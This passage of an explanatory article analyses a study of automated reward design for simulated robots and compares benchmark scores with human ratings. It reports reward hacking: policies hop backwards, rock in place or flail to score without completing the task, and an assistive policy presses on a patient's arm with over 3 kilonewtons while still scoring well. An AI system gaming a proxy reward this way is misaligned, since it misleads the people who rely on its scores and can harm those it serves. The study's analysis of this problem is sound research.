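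But multiplying the terms, like adding them, does not make up for terms that are missing. The formula does not include the robot's steps, its arms or which foot is on the ground. The effort factor does little to limit how hard the robot works, because a robot that runs every motor at its limit loses at most 20% of its reward. The formula also does not penalise speeds above 1 metre per second, although the stated goal is to stay close to that speed.

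In the BIRD study, the learned policies often flailed wildly. The researchers rated 67 of them on the walking and crawling tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check that the unnatural movement wasn't just an artefact of training, they wrote two policies by hand that earned a comparable reward. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place.

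Hopping backwards works only if the speed factor measures movement in a fixed direction, whichever way the robot is facing. Sferrazza and colleagues define it that way in their description of the task, but their formula uses the direction the robot faces. The backward hop succeeded, which suggests that the program uses the fixed direction.

Rocking makes more sense as a way to exploit the crawling reward, most of which is a weighted sum:

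r = tunnel × (0.1·effort + 0.25·height + 0.25·orientation + 0.4·speed)

The tunnel factor is 1 while the robot stays within the tunnel's width. A robot that holds a perfect crawling posture without moving can earn up to 0.6 per step. If it instead spends half the time rocking forward at 1 metre per second and the other half rocking back, it earns the speed reward when moving forward and gets no penalty when moving back. This adds an average of 0.2 per step, for a total of about 0.8. The bicycle that rode in circles was likewise rewarded for progress without being penalised for moving away.

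These examples show that strange behaviour can score well under these rewards, but not that it scores better than normal behaviour. A steady crawl at 1 metre per second would earn close to 1 per step, more than rocking, so a better learner should eventually stop rocking. A smooth walk would probably also earn slightly more than flailing, because it takes less effort. But it would have no clear advantage over an equally efficient backward hop, so a better learner could settle on either.

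### How well the scores matched human ratings

Two people rated 257 video clips of trained policies to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged how fully the robot had completed its task and, except for the MuJoCo tasks, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the clips rank in the same order by rating and by score.

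| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The ratings matched the scores well on Meta-World, where raters could easily see whether a drawer was open. The correlations were low on HumanoidBench and Assistax, for different reasons. On HumanoidBench, the score was higher than the ratings because the benchmark rewards any upright, forward movement, even when the raters didn't consider it walking. On Assistax, the ratings were higher than the score. Raters often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the patient, so the score may have been the better measure of completion.

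A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the Assistax reward, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward includes a term for contact force, but it is summed over 1,000 steps, so a brief dangerous push may lower the total only slightly. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

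The rating study is small. Both raters were among the paper's authors and knew its purpose, although they didn't know which system had produced each clip. They both rated completion on only 24 of the clips, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.83. The correlation for naturalness was 0.54. On HumanoidBench, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and more raters probably wouldn't change that result. Unnatural behaviour was less common overall. Of the 75 clips showing a largely completed task, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

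### Can better search replace better scores?

The case for better search is strong when the score reliably measures the behaviour people want. People tuning by hand try only a few of the possible rewards, and they often settle on one that suits a single learning algorithm or specifies the wrong task. An automated search can train dozens of policies and discard the rewards that fail, including those that a policy exploits without completing the task. On Meta-World, where scores and human ratings largely agree, a reward with a higher score usually produces better robot behaviour.

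On HumanoidBench, the same search selects for whatever the benchmark's reward allows, so it would choose a fast, flailing robot over one that walked naturally but too slowly. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as these systems get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They didn't compare the behaviour from weaker and stronger searches to test this. The traffic simulator in which larger networks blocked the on-ramp makes their prediction plausible, but in that study the researchers strengthened the learner and left the reward unchanged.

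Replacing the score with a vision model's judgment only partly helps. The BIRD researchers compared Claude Opus 5's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. On high-scoring policies, the average gap almost doubled, to about 0.42, while the gap for human raters stayed near 0.23 at every score level. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement, but not why the model did so much worse than people. A search guided by such a judge may have trouble telling a good policy from a very good one.

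The researchers recommend giving the judge measurements that are hard to see on video, such as speed when the task depends on it. ERA-U already does this but still didn't achieve consistent success and natural behaviour on Assistax or HumanoidBench. ERA-U ranks rewards by how completely the robot did the task, so a robot that reaches the right speed by flailing can still get a good rating.
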